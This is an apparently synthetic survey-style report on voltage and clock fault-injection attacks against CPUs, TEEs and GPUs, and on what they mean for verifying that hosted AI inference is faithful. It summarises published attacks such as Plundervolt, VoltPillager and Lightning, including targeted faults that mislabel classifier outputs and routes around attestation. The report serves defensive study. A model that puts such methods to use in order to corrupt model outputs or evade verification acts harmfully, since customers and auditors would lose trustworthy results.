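# Voltage and frequency fault attacks on rented accelerators and the verification of AI inference

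## Faithful inference and how a chip comes to compute wrongly

Most people who use a large language model send their prompts to a data center run by someone else, where the model computes a reply. This computation is called inference. The customer sees the reply and the bill, but not which model ran, at what numerical precision, or on which chip. Verifiable inference refers to schemes that give the customer or an auditor evidence of these details.

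A processor that runs at too low a supply voltage or too high a clock frequency can return wrong results without reporting any error. Security researchers have used a technique called fault injection to cause such errors deliberately, both in CPUs and in GPUs, the graphics processors on which most language models run. Fault injection leaves the model and the software unchanged. This makes it an awkward case for verifying inference, because much of the worry so far has been about providers who swap the model or change the software.

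### What counts as faithful

Inference is faithful when the returned output is what the agreed model, input, number format and sampling rule produce, up to ordinary rounding differences. The sampling rule is the procedure for picking each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's probabilities. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a verification method in which the agreement is a specification that fixes the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed of the random number generator. Sharing the seed leaves very little room for the output to vary, and in the paper's tests over 98% of tokens matched exactly between the provider's run and the verifier's.

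Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security for hosted models, offer a formal definition of something close to this, which they call service integrity. Let M\* be the model the customer contracted for and S whatever actually answers the requests. Then for every input x the service must satisfy

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

where D is an agreed distance between the two distributions of outputs and ε is an allowance for harmless numerical differences. (A second condition, that the bill match the tokens consumed, does not matter here.)

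Their definition compares distributions, which makes it a little too loose for hardware faults. If a fault spoils one answer in ten thousand, the distribution of answers moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation, the usual measure of such shifts. That would probably fit inside any ε the parties could agree on, even though some customers would receive wrong answers. From here on, faithful inference therefore refers to a property of each single output.

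Unfaithful inference can have ordinary causes. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit of nine commercial providers in mid-2024, in which 11 of 31 endpoints had output distributions that differed from those of the published model weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. A customer reading one reply at a time would have little chance of noticing a fault of that size when the company running the servers can miss it for so long.

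Four roles recur in this report. The provider sells the model output, the host operator controls the physical server, a tenant rents time on that server, and the verifier checks the evidence. One party may hold several roles. For example, a startup that serves an open model from rented GPUs is both provider and tenant, while a large laboratory with its own data centers is both provider and host operator. These distinctions matter because an honest startup can still pass on a wrong answer that its host operator's hardware produced.

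### Evidence about the result and evidence about the machine

The simplest way for a verifier to check a result is to recompute it by running the same model on the same input and comparing the outputs. In some schemes, the provider also sends fingerprints with the text, which are compressed records of the model's intermediate values, to give the verifier more to compare. A cryptographic proof lets the verifier confirm the calculation without repeating it.

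Attestation is evidence of which device, firmware and software are running. Chips with a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the server's operator, can provide this evidence in a report signed with a key held in the hardware. A verifier who concludes from this report that the output is right also assumes that the chip carries out its instructions correctly.

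Running the correct software nearly always produces the correct output. But if the chip computes wrongly, the output is false even though everything in the attestation report is true. A verifier might detect the error by recomputing the output on a healthy chip, but can't detect it from the report alone unless the report also covers the conditions under which the chip was running.

Customers also cannot freely choose which kind of evidence to use. Zhou and colleagues categorized 50 published defenses for hosted models, and every cryptographic or hardware mechanism among them that protects against the provider needs the provider's cooperation.

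### The timing condition

A digital chip works in steps. At each tick of the clock, small storage elements called flip-flops capture the values computed by the logic gates between them and pass those values to the next stage. Signals take time to pass through the gates. If a signal arrives after the clock edge that should capture it, which is called a timing violation, the flip-flop may store a wrong value.

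How long a signal takes depends on the supply voltage. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, a study of GPUs run at reduced voltage, give the standard relation and the condition that goes with it:

t ∝ V / (V − V_th)^a, and t ≤ 1/f

Here t is the delay, V is the supply voltage, and V_th is the threshold voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct properly. The exponent a depends on the manufacturing process and is typically between 1 and 2. The clock frequency is f, so 1/f is the time between ticks. The condition must hold on every path through the logic.

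When V falls, the top and bottom of the fraction both shrink, but the bottom shrinks faster because the fixed amount V_th is subtracted from V there. Each further step down in voltage therefore adds more delay than the last. In a hypothetical case with a = 1.5, cutting the voltage by a tenth lengthens the delay by about 15% if the supply starts at three times the threshold, and by about 26% if it starts at twice the threshold.

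Inverting the same relation gives the highest frequency that a given voltage can support. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing that tolerates errors, gives it as f ∝ (V − V_th)^a / V. A signal misses its clock edge if the frequency rises above this limit, or if the voltage drops until the limit falls below the frequency. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an introductory survey of fault injection, cite experiments in which clock and voltage disturbances produced identical faults, and they class the two as functionally one method. Faults of this kind therefore depend on voltage and frequency together, a pair of values that engineers call the operating point. In normal use, chips change the operating point constantly to save power, through a function called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS).

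Manufacturers set the supply voltage higher than a typical chip needs, because transistors vary from chip to chip and slow down with age, and because the voltage dips when many circuits switch at once. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues, 2020) reports a margin of up to 20% on four Nvidia GPUs, all from generations now long out of date. Lowering the voltage within this margin reduces power use without changing the chip's results.

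Past the margin, faults quickly become more frequent. Omidi and colleagues model the chance of a fault as roughly e^(−β(V − V_min)), where V_min is the lowest stable voltage and β describes how sensitive the chip is. The rise is steep because designers gain nothing by making any path much faster than the slowest, so a large number of the chip's paths sit close to the timing limit. Each path is also used millions or billions of times a second, so even one that fails on a tiny fraction of its uses produces frequent faults.

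In *Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing*, Rinkinen, Safarpour and colleagues (2025) lowered the voltage of a matrix-multiplication unit to save power. They had built the unit on a reconfigurable chip (an FPGA) to decode radio signals. The share of wrongly decoded bits stayed at its normal 4% until the hardware began to fail, then rose to almost 70% just beyond that point. At each of three slower clock speeds, they could lower the voltage further before the first failure, as the timing condition predicts.

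Memory faults also rise sharply once the voltage drops too low, but they occur in the stored bits rather than from a late signal. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021) covers the memory that sits beside the processor in many AI accelerators. It reports no faults within the voltage margin and exponential growth in faults below it. At the lowest voltages the memory stopped working, and it needed a restart even after the voltage was restored.

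A chip has a band between safe operation and a crash in which it keeps running but gives some wrong answers. Papadimitriou and colleagues found this band on every FPGA board they tested, though its edges differed even between two boards of the same model. The effect of the errors also depends on which circuit fails. In *VeSGA* (2026), which describes a small graph classifier on an FPGA, errors in the part that handles data degraded the results gradually, but the effects of errors in the control logic did not stay mild. Data errors are more troublesome for verification because they are less obvious than a crash.

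### One wrong bit in a number

The harm a wrong bit does depends on its position in the number. Language models commonly compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The exponent sets the number's scale and the mantissa its digits. The number 0.75 is 1.5 × 2^−1, and a single flipped bit can change it in either of the following ways.

| | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Value |
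|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 01111110 | 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit flipped | 0 | 01111110 | 1000001 | about 0.754 |
| Highest exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11111110 | 1000000 | about 2.6 × 10^38 |

The first error is about half a percent. The second produces a number close to the largest the format can hold. *RangeGuard* (2026), a proposal for protecting neural networks against memory errors, states the general rule. A mantissa error is always smaller than the number itself, even if all seven mantissa bits flip. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^p). For the top bit, that factor is 2^128. Every number smaller than 2 has a zero in the top bit, so flipping it always multiplies the number.

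Hardware errors seldom produce obviously wrong values. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in individual gates of a data-center GPU and studied the resulting silent data corruption, meaning wrong results for which the hardware raises no error. Only 1.01% of these results were infinity or "not a number", the two values that a program can easily recognize as nonsense. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events involved just one bit, so the table above is a simplification. The simulated defects were permanent, with a gate stuck at 0 or 1, and errors from a late signal may not follow the same pattern.

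### Why honest runs disagree

Requiring the two results to match to the last bit would often reject honest runs. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of additions affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. In the first calculation, rounding removes the 0.1 before the subtraction.

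Every layer of a language model adds up long lists of numbers, and the order can change from one request to the next. Horace He argues that this happens mostly because the batch size changes. Servers process several customers' requests together, the number of requests depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. People often blame the many processor cores that run at once and finish in no fixed order, but He points out that the same calculation on the same batch gives the same bits every time. A customer's answer can therefore depend very slightly on other customers' requests.

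Slight numerical differences can lead a model to give different answers. Horace He sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open model from the Qwen family, with the sampling set to take the likeliest token every time. The responses should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's responses.

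Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured variation in token probabilities rather than in the generated text. They ran four models on four kinds of accelerator, 50 times for each configuration, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations occurred in tokens whose probability was neither near 0 nor near 1. This follows from how the model's raw scores are converted into probabilities in the last step of the calculation. A small change in a token's score changes its probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and zero at 0 and 1, so honest runs diverge where the model was nearly undecided.

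Honest runs can differ numerically, so a verifier needs a tolerance, which is the difference they will accept. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs experimentally by collecting scores from runs known to be honest, on all the hardware they regard as acceptable. They flag a provider whose score falls outside the range of those scores. The scheme is no longer complete if the tolerance is so tight that it rejects honest results, and no longer sound if the tolerance is so loose that it accepts wrong ones. Accepting more kinds of hardware widens the range. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled two GPU types for one of their models, the smallest deviation they tested became harder to distinguish from the variation between honest runs.

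How much tolerance a verifier needs depends partly on how much slowdown people will accept. He rewrote the relevant software so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends the idea to different types of GPU by fixing the order of additions for each size of problem. If the provider and verifier both use such software, the verifier can require an exact match again. Karvonen and colleagues expect that many real deployments won't use it, because providers run different software and mixed hardware.

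Any tolerance for rounding differences can also let small hardware errors through. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of 0.75 changes it by exactly one rounding step, and nobody could distinguish that from honest rounding by looking at the result alone. Omidi and colleagues mostly saw faults of this kind when they ran an Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU at reduced voltage and repeated one multiplication a billion times. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa. A trained image classifier kept almost the same accuracy under those conditions, which suggests that most such errors do no harm. But accuracy is an average over many answers, so it can hide changes in individual ones. Even with no hardware fault, eight runs in a thousand gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York".

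## Voltage and clock attacks on CPUs

Manufacturers gave operating systems control over a processor's voltage and clock frequency because the operating system knows how busy the machine is and can judge when to slow the chip down to save power. The designers of these controls gave little thought to security, according to *CLKscrew* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017), the first security review of dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS).

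Only the most privileged software on a machine can use the voltage and frequency controls. That software can already read and change almost everything on the machine, so an attacker who controls it usually has little need for a fault attack. The main exception is the contents of a TEE, which are off limits even to the operating system. Researchers therefore aimed nearly all of the attacks described here at TEEs.

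### Privileged software on a phone and on Intel chips

Tang and colleagues attacked a Nexus 6 smartphone, whose ARM processor has a TEE called TrustZone. The attack used a malicious driver in the phone's kernel, the core of its operating system, and required no physical access. It pushed the clock beyond its normal limits, which made TrustZone code miscalculate. The researchers worked out a secret key for AES, a standard cipher, from the faulty outputs. In a second attack, they used a fault to defeat TrustZone's signature check, so that it loaded a program they had signed themselves. The vendors reproduced the fault on a test device within three weeks of hearing about it.

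In 2019 Pengfei Qiu and colleagues broke TrustZone on the same model of phone with VoltJockey, an attack that manipulates the voltage. *V0LTpwn* (Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, 2019) explains why Intel processors looked like harder targets. The phone let software choose almost any pair of voltage and frequency, and each core had its own clock, so the attacker could confine a fault to the victim's core. On Intel chips all the cores share one voltage, so lowering it can also cause faults in the attacker's own code. Intel chips also have circuits that detect hardware errors and correct or report them.

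Three teams nevertheless succeeded against Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's TEE, which lets a program place code and data in a protected area called an enclave. All three used the same voltage control, which Intel had not publicly documented. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues tested nine Intel Core processors with SGX and got wrong results from every one. Their attacker controlled the operating system but never touched the machine. In their tests, multiplications and Intel's built-in AES instructions failed, but additions and simple logical operations did not. This is probably because signals take longer to pass through the multiplication and AES circuits, so they are the first to miss the clock edge.

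The faulty AES results revealed the full 128-bit key. For RSA, a method used for digital signatures, one faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit key. Cryptographers had known since the 1990s that faults could expose keys, but Murdock and colleagues also corrupted ordinary code that contained no bugs. Programs often multiply to locate an item in a list, and in a demonstration enclave, a wrong product made the enclave write a secret to memory that the attacker controlled. The team mentions machine learning as an example of code that multiplies so often that checking every product would slow it considerably.

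The VoltJockey team corrupted a demonstration version of AES inside SGX, as Murdock, Oswald and colleagues (2020) describe in a magazine article on Plundervolt.

Kenjar and colleagues had the same privileges and attacked three models of Intel Core i7. They caused faults in vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and the chip's error detection missed them. In a small enclave written for the test, they changed which branch of the program ran, succeeding in 99% of runs on the cores where the attack worked best. Their conclusion attributes that figure to code from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, but the measurement comes from the test enclave. The success rate never exceeded 8% with a different program running alongside, and one of the processor's four cores produced almost no faults.

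Cores on the same chip also failed in different ways. Of 1,000 faults on one core of an i7-8700K, 999 flipped a single bit, while on another core 998 flipped three or more. Each core's faults stayed within its own set of bit positions, even in a later test.

### How a TEE fails when nobody breaks its rules

A TEE bars software outside an enclave from reading or altering the enclave's memory. SGX also encrypts enclave data in main memory and checks it for tampering. This check had already stopped one kind of fault attack, Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. Rowhammer can corrupt an enclave's stored data, but the check then fails and the whole machine halts.

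A voltage fault happens inside the processor, before the result reaches memory. SGX then encrypts and protects the wrong value as if it were correct.

During such an attack, the operating system only uses a power control that it has permission to use. Nothing outside the enclave reads or writes protected data, and the enclave's code is unchanged. Tang and colleagues say that the root cause of their attack is "neither a hardware nor a software bug" and blame the basic design of power management, in which the same regulators serve trusted and untrusted code. Better software cannot fully solve this, because even a program that has been mathematically proven correct can fail if the processor does not carry out each instruction as its manual describes.

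In 2019, SGX attestation did not cover the chip's voltage and frequency, so it gave no sign of such faults. Murdock and colleagues also caused faults in the instructions that SGX uses to derive keys and to attest one enclave to another on the same machine. The damaged reports failed their checks, so these faults did not let anyone forge a report. The team left open whether the wrong keys could leak information about the processor's long-term secrets.

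None of these attacks targeted an AI model. But a provider who ran the agreed model in an enclave would rely on the same guarantee, and a corrupted multiplication in the model would do harm by making the output wrong, without any key recovery.

### A negative result on AMD

The Intel results do not necessarily apply to other manufacturers' chips. In *Software-based Undervolting Faults in AMD Zen Processors*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Lübeck, Rabich (2020) first reproduced the faults on an Intel machine, including faults in AES inside an enclave. Rabich then tried to cause faults in multiplications, AES encryption and square roots on an AMD Ryzen 5. The machine crashed or froze many times but never returned a wrong result. Rabich concluded that undervolting was "an unlikely attack vector".

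The thesis offers several possible explanations. AMD's chips may have no usable voltage range between correct operation and a crash. The available control also changed the voltage in coarser steps than Intel's, and the chip's power controller sometimes automatically lowered the clock to suit the reduced voltage. The experiments may therefore have missed a narrow range in which faults occur. Rabich could not test AMD's EPYC server processors because the control did not work on them.

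This is one student's work on a desktop chip whose power controller AMD has barely documented, so it is weak evidence about AMD servers. It does show that lowering a chip's voltage does not guarantee usable errors. Murdock and colleagues also tried their voltage control on an older Intel Xeon server processor without SGX, where it had no apparent effect on the voltage.

### Intel's fix and what attestation now reports

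Intel's December 2019 security advisory (Intel, 2019) credits all three teams and rates the problem as high in severity. It covers sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors and some smaller Xeon families. A month earlier, Intel had issued a separate advisory on the voltage interface of Xeon Scalable, its main line for data centers. That advisory, Intel's *2019.2 IPU* (2019), rates the problem as medium and lists only denial of service as its impact, which would mean that an attacker could make a server unavailable but not falsify its results.

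Intel treats the December problem as a vulnerability only on machines where SGX is switched on. This makes sense because without a TEE, a privileged attacker can change the software directly. Tenants seem to have posed little danger, since Murdock and colleagues found no real cloud set-up that let a customer's virtual machine access the voltage control. The threat came from the host operator, or from someone who had taken over the host's operating system.

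Intel's remedy combined new firmware from the computer's manufacturer, which could disable the voltage control at startup, with a processor update that made the state of that control part of SGX attestation. Intel's table of attestation results for developers, last revised in June 2025, confirms that the attestation change took effect. It lists the status "ConfigurationNeeded" for a machine whose voltage control is unlocked. The processor also derives different attestation keys depending on whether the control was disabled at startup, so a host operator cannot simply claim that an unlocked machine is locked.

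This is a useful precedent for verifiable inference. Intel accepted that a verifier needs to know something about how the chip's operating point can change, and it included that information in evidence the verifier can check remotely.

The evidence is fairly coarse, however, because other settings, such as integrated graphics, can produce the same status. Intel's earlier attestation service also listed the relevant advisories, but Intel's support page warns that a fixed problem stays on the list until the owner has fixed all the others. Intel lets verifiers set their own policy on whether to trust such a machine.

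The fix also depends on the computer's manufacturer. On Intel's support forum, a user called yunfeng7854 reported being unable to clear the warnings, and an Intel moderator explained that the vendor had not implemented the lock. A verifier that required a clean status would have to reject that machine, even if its owner was honest.

### Ways around the lock

Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, changed a processor's voltage without using the control that Intel had locked. Servers usually contain a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators manage them remotely even when the main processor is off. On a Supermicro X11 server board with an Intel Xeon processor, weaknesses in this controller let an attacker change the main processor's voltage. The attacker needed root access (full administrative rights) on the server's operating system, but not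 the controller's password or physical access.

Lowering the voltage caused the same faults inside an SGX enclave as the earlier attacks, and Chen and Oswald conclude that an attacker could use these faults to recover secret keys. Raising the voltage far above its specified range destroyed the processor.

The weakness was in the design of particular boards. Chen and Oswald also crashed two other X11 boards by lowering their voltage, but Supermicro's next-generation board resisted the attack. It accepts only properly signed firmware for its management controller and filters the commands that can reach the voltage regulator, the chip that supplies the processor's power. Supermicro had designed these protections before it heard about PMFault.

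SGX attestation could not have exposed the attack on the older board, because SGX does not check the management controller or its firmware. Even if attestation had correctly reported that the processor's own voltage control was locked, the enclave's results could still have been wrong.

With physical access, an attacker does not even need a weak management controller. Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020), in *VoltPillager*, attached an inexpensive device to the motherboard and sent their own commands to the voltage regulator. They recovered RSA keys from enclaves, and the attack worked on fully patched Intel machines with the voltage control locked. They also found a new kind of fault, in which a write to memory seemed to take effect too late and the next instruction used the old value. In a test enclave, this made correct code write outside the range its programmer had set. (On AMD servers,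 physical attackers have gone after a separate security processor, as Chen and Oswald note, and left the main CPU alone.)

VoltPillager shows the main limit of Intel's fix. The lock assures a verifier that software cannot request a dangerous voltage through one particular control, but the verifier still does not know what voltage the chip is receiving. Chen and colleagues argue that securing the link between processor and regulator would not solve this, because a determined attacker could replace the regulator.

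The processor could instead monitor its own supply and stop if the voltage fell too low. The voltage readings available on the chips that Chen and colleagues studied came too slowly to catch a brief drop, so they suggest dedicated circuits for future processors. In 2023, Chen and Oswald cited voltage monitoring that Intel had presented for critical parts of its systems.

Until such hardware is common, Chen and colleagues suggest that enclaves run sensitive instructions twice and compare the results. In their experience, the same fault is very unlikely to occur twice in quick succession, though they call for more research on this. However, when Murdock and colleagues disturbed SGX's key derivation in their Plundervolt experiments, the processor usually produced the same wrong key each time, even after a restart. Two matching answers from one chip are therefore weaker evidence of a correct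 result than matching answers from two separate machines, at least when someone is deliberately causing the faults.

Intel declined to address VoltPillager, replying that opening the case and tampering with the hardware was "out of scope for SGX threat model". Chen and colleagues object that many researchers and cloud companies present SGX as protection against an untrusted cloud provider, who has physical access to the servers. Intel's position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers taking over the operating system. It is much less helpful for verifying inference, because the customer may distrust the host operator, who can open the case at any time.

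## Voltage and clock attacks on GPUs running neural networks

A GPU has its own supply voltage and clock, but it takes power-management commands from software on the server's CPU. Whoever controls that software may be able to set a voltage and clock frequency at which the GPU miscalculates. Majid Sabbagh, Yunsi Fei and David Kaeli showed this in 2020 with an attack they called "overdrive", which they also described in a short paper, *Overdrive Fault Attacks on GPUs* (2021). According to Wang and Oswald's 2024 survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, this was the first fault attack on a GPU that did not involve opening up the chip.

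The first attack targeted encryption on an AMD GPU. It caused faults at random points in the GPU's computation, which is often enough to attack encryption. In a cipher such as AES, an error in one bit soon spreads to many others, and an attacker can compare faulty outputs with correct ones to work back toward the key. The CPU attacks on AES exploited the same property.

The team next attacked image classifiers, neural networks that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. These are harder to disturb because, as Wang and Oswald explain, the later layers of a trained network usually absorb random errors from the earlier ones. The second attack controlled the timing of the faults more precisely and made a classifier return wrong labels. The team also analyzed how the faults led to silent data corruption, which they had not done for their first attack.

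The last step of classification shows why most errors make no difference. The network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. If the right label scores s₁, a rival scores s₂, and faults add errors e₁ and e₂ to them, the rival wins only when

e₂ − e₁ > s₁ − s₂

Suppose a network scores a photograph 9.1 for "cat" and 6.4 for "dog". Faults change the answer only if they reduce the difference between the two scores by more than 2.7. A small error in one of the many products behind each score will not do that. An attacker needs either a very large error or errors in the values that most affect the gap between the leading labels.

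### Lightning

The preprint *Lightning* (2021) presents an attack designed around this difficulty. Pengfei Qiu, who had led the VoltJockey attacks on phones and Intel chips, is a co-author.

The preprint assumes that a customer runs a model in a virtual machine on a cloud server and does not trust the hypervisor, the software that divides the server among customers. Security features stop the hypervisor from reading the customer's memory, but it still controls the GPU's power settings. The attacker is therefore the host operator, or someone who has taken over the host's software, and the victim is the customer. The attacks on Intel's SGX involve much the same situation.

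The team tested three Nvidia GPUs and four image classifiers: LeNet-5, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and MobileNet. The classifiers are all small by current standards. The original LeNet-5, from the 1990s, has about 60,000 parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. AlexNet, the largest of the four in their standard forms, has about 60 million, while large language models have billions or more.

Random faults reduced the classifiers' accuracy by only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points, which fits Wang and Oswald's claim that later layers absorb errors. The team then looked for "sensitive targets", the parts of a model's computation that most affect its answer. Faults aimed at these cut average accuracy from about 98% to 30.8%.

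In that experiment, the attacker could choose the targets for a particular input. In a second version, the attacker chose them without knowing which picture the customer would submit, and average accuracy still fell to 37.2%. The second figure is more relevant to a cloud, because a host operator who is locked out of the tenant's memory would not normally see the input.

The team also tried to force LeNet-5, the smallest of the four networks, to return a particular wrong label, and succeeded in 67.9% of attempts. If the network was classifying the ten handwritten digits, its usual task, a random wrong answer would match the attacker's choice only about one time in nine. So the attack gave real control over the output, at least for this network.

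In *Lightning*, the later journal version, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2023) report an average accuracy loss of 69.1%, slightly more than in the preprint, and leave the 67.9% figure unchanged. They also state in the abstract that GPUs had so far remained secure against this type of attack, which is hard to reconcile with the overdrive work.

### How far Lightning carries

These experiments used a set of containers on a Windows machine as the cloud. A container is a packaged program that runs separately from other containers but normally shares an operating-system kernel with them, so it is less isolated than a virtual machine. The preprint's threat model assumes a hypervisor that controls the GPU but cannot read the guest's memory, and the experiments did not recreate this setup. They did show that software outside the container could corrupt a calculation inside it. The preprint's subtitle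 mentions "GPU Clouds", but the journal version's title and abstract do not mention clouds.

The three GPUs were consumer and laptop parts, whose makers expect owners to adjust voltages and clocks. A cloud server may handle those controls differently, so the attack's success on these cards does not show that a host operator could repeat it on rented hardware.

A more basic problem is that the preprint assumes an attacker without access to the model's weights, yet its search for sensitive targets requires evaluating the victim model. It is difficult to see how a host operator who cannot read the tenant's memory would do that. Without the search, the attacker can only inject random faults, which reduce accuracy by a few points.

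This objection is weaker in some of the cases that matter for verifiable inference. A provider that is also the host operator already has the model. A host operator whose tenant serves an openly published model can get a copy if it knows which model the tenant uses. As with the CPU attacks, though, an attacker has reason to use faults only when a TEE or some other check rules out simply changing the software.

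The attack may also be easier to time on small classifiers than on a commercial service, though the Lightning experiments do not settle this. A classifier that has the GPU to itself performs the same operations in the same order for every image. A language-model server processes requests from many customers in constantly changing groups, so an attacker would have a harder time predicting which calculation the GPU would be doing when the fault arrived. A host operator can, however, observe more about this than an outsider can.

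The accuracy figures can also be misleading about the danger. Customers would soon notice a service that was right only 30.8% of the time. If every request was equally exposed, a customer who sent ten pictures with known labels would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of getting ten correct answers. A drop of that size is therefore more a problem of sabotage than of verification. The 67.9% figure is more worrying for the faithfulness of single outputs, because it suggests that an attacker could change one chosen answer and leave the service's overall accuracy almost untouched.

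### Undervolted GPUs that keep their accuracy

Other researchers have lowered the voltage of GPUs without intending to attack them, and their results look much less alarming. In the most recent study, from August 2026, Omidi and colleagues ran an Nvidia RTX 3090 at its lowest stable voltage. The errors were mostly in the mantissa, and a trained classifier lost almost no accuracy. They concluded that individual faults on this GPU were too small to change a prediction in a single pass through the network.

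The errors did have an effect when they accumulated. The study's purpose was to train classifiers at reduced voltage, so that the faults acted as random noise in every training step. The resulting networks were better at resisting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, and they reached full accuracy on ordinary pictures. An undervolted GPU can therefore make errors throughout a long computation and still complete it, without the errors showing in the usual accuracy figures.

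Undervolting studies on AMD cards show more precisely where the errors come from. Mendes, Tomás and Roma (2022), in *Decoupling GPGPU voltage-frequency scaling for deep-learning applications*, wrote small test programs that each stressed a different part of the GPU. They ran these on two cards of different generations, a Vega 10 Frontier Edition and a Radeon 5700 XT. As the voltage fell, the cards first worked normally, then returned some wrong results, and finally crashed, though some parts of the chip went straight from working normally to crashing.

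| Part of the GPU | Behavior at reduced voltage |
|---|---|
| Main memory (Vega 10 only) | No errors or crashes anywhere in the range tested |
| Level 2 cache, a small, fast memory on the chip | Correct results until the GPU crashed |
| Arithmetic units | Wrong results at high clock speeds, then a crash |

The result for main memory may only mean that the tested range stopped short of the point where faults begin, since other researchers found many faults in high-bandwidth memory at very low voltages. The difference between the cache and the arithmetic units is more informative, because it means that the same undervolted card can crash on one job and return wrong numbers without reporting an error on another. Mendes and colleagues saw the effect of this on matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, where the arithmetic units limited how far the voltage could fall for small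 matrices and traffic between cache and main memory limited it for large ones. The safe range also shrank when the chip ran hot, so a voltage and frequency that are safe when the chip is cool may not be safe after hours of heavy work.

The team measured how large the errors were. They first compared honest runs at normal voltage, which could differ by up to one part in a million because the software did not always perform its operations in the same order. They then counted a result as wrong only if it was off by at least one part in 100,000. A verifier would set its tolerance from honest runs in the same way.

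At the lowest usable voltage, about 98% of the results of a fully connected layer (essentially one matrix multiplication) were still accurate. Mendes and colleagues put the relative error in the other 2% at about 0.14%. That is tiny for a classifier, but more than a thousand times the difference between honest runs. A verifier who could see the results at full 32-bit precision could easily spot the errors.

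The same errors would be much harder to see in bfloat16, where neighboring numbers are between 0.4% and 0.8% apart. If a GPU added up a result at higher precision and then rounded it to bfloat16, the rounding would usually remove an error of 0.14%. An error that survived would look like an ordinary rounding difference of one step. So whether a verifier can see a fault of a given size depends a good deal on the number format of the evidence it receives.

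Mendes and colleagues also trained four complete image classifiers at reduced voltage. The final accuracy of each was within 0.3 percentage points of its value at normal voltage, higher for some and lower for others.

In *Shavette*, Rinkinen, Koskinen and colleagues (2024) lowered the voltage of an AMD RX 5600 XT running VGG-16, another image classifier, until the card crashed. They added checksums to the calculation to detect arithmetic errors. Errors first appeared well above the crash voltage and became more frequent as the voltage fell. The classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of test pictures did not drop, even with a few hundred errors near the voltage where they first appeared.

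Errors appeared in the layers that multiply and add long before they appeared in the simpler operations between them. Rinkinen and colleagues suggest that this is because signals take longer to pass through the multipliers, which would match the Plundervolt experiments on Intel chips. They also found that the GPU's control logic kept working long after its arithmetic had begun to fail. This is a problem for a verifier because the GPU can keep running while it produces wrong results.

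All three teams wanted to save electricity. Omidi and colleagues cut power use by 34% to 39%, Mendes and colleagues cut the energy for training by up to 38%, and Rinkinen and colleagues cut the energy for each inference by 18% to 25%. Savings of this size would appeal to any company with a large electricity bill, so a host operator might run its GPUs close to the point where faults begin for ordinary commercial reasons, and cause faults without meaning to. A customer who receives a wrong answer is let down whether or not the fault was deliberate, so a scheme for verifiable inference should not depend on the operator having a motive to cheat.

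### How both findings can hold

These studies seem at first to contradict Lightning. Omidi and colleagues found that undervolting an Nvidia GPU hardly changed a classifier's accuracy, while the Lightning team used DVFS to lower average accuracy to 30.8% on other Nvidia GPUs. The choice of models probably does not explain the difference, since both teams used versions of LeNet and MobileNet.

Most of the difference comes from where the faults fall. The undervolting studies let errors land anywhere, as did Lightning's first test, which lowered accuracy by only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points. Lightning found the large drop when it aimed faults at the sensitive targets. The undervolting studies are therefore best compared with Lightning's random faults, and those results differ by only a few percentage points.

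A rough calculation shows why random mantissa errors have so little effect. The 32-bit format that Omidi and colleagues examined has 23 mantissa bits, and flipping any one of the lowest twelve changes a number by at most 0.025%. If a score is the sum of a thousand products of similar size, an error of 0.025% in one product changes the score by 0.000025%. In the cat and dog example, faults had to close a gap of 2.7 between scores of 9.1 and 6.4. Changing the label would take an enormous number of such errors, all in the same direction, but random errors occur in both directions and largely cancel out.

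The remaining few points may come from how hard each team pushed the hardware. Omidi and colleagues looked for the lowest voltage at which a whole training run would reliably finish. That rules out any voltage that causes faults severe enough to ruin the run, such as frequent errors in the exponent. The Lightning attack used brief disturbances, and a chip may briefly survive conditions under which it could not run for an hour. Faults under those conditions may well be larger or more numerous. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody has measured both kinds of fault on the same GPU.

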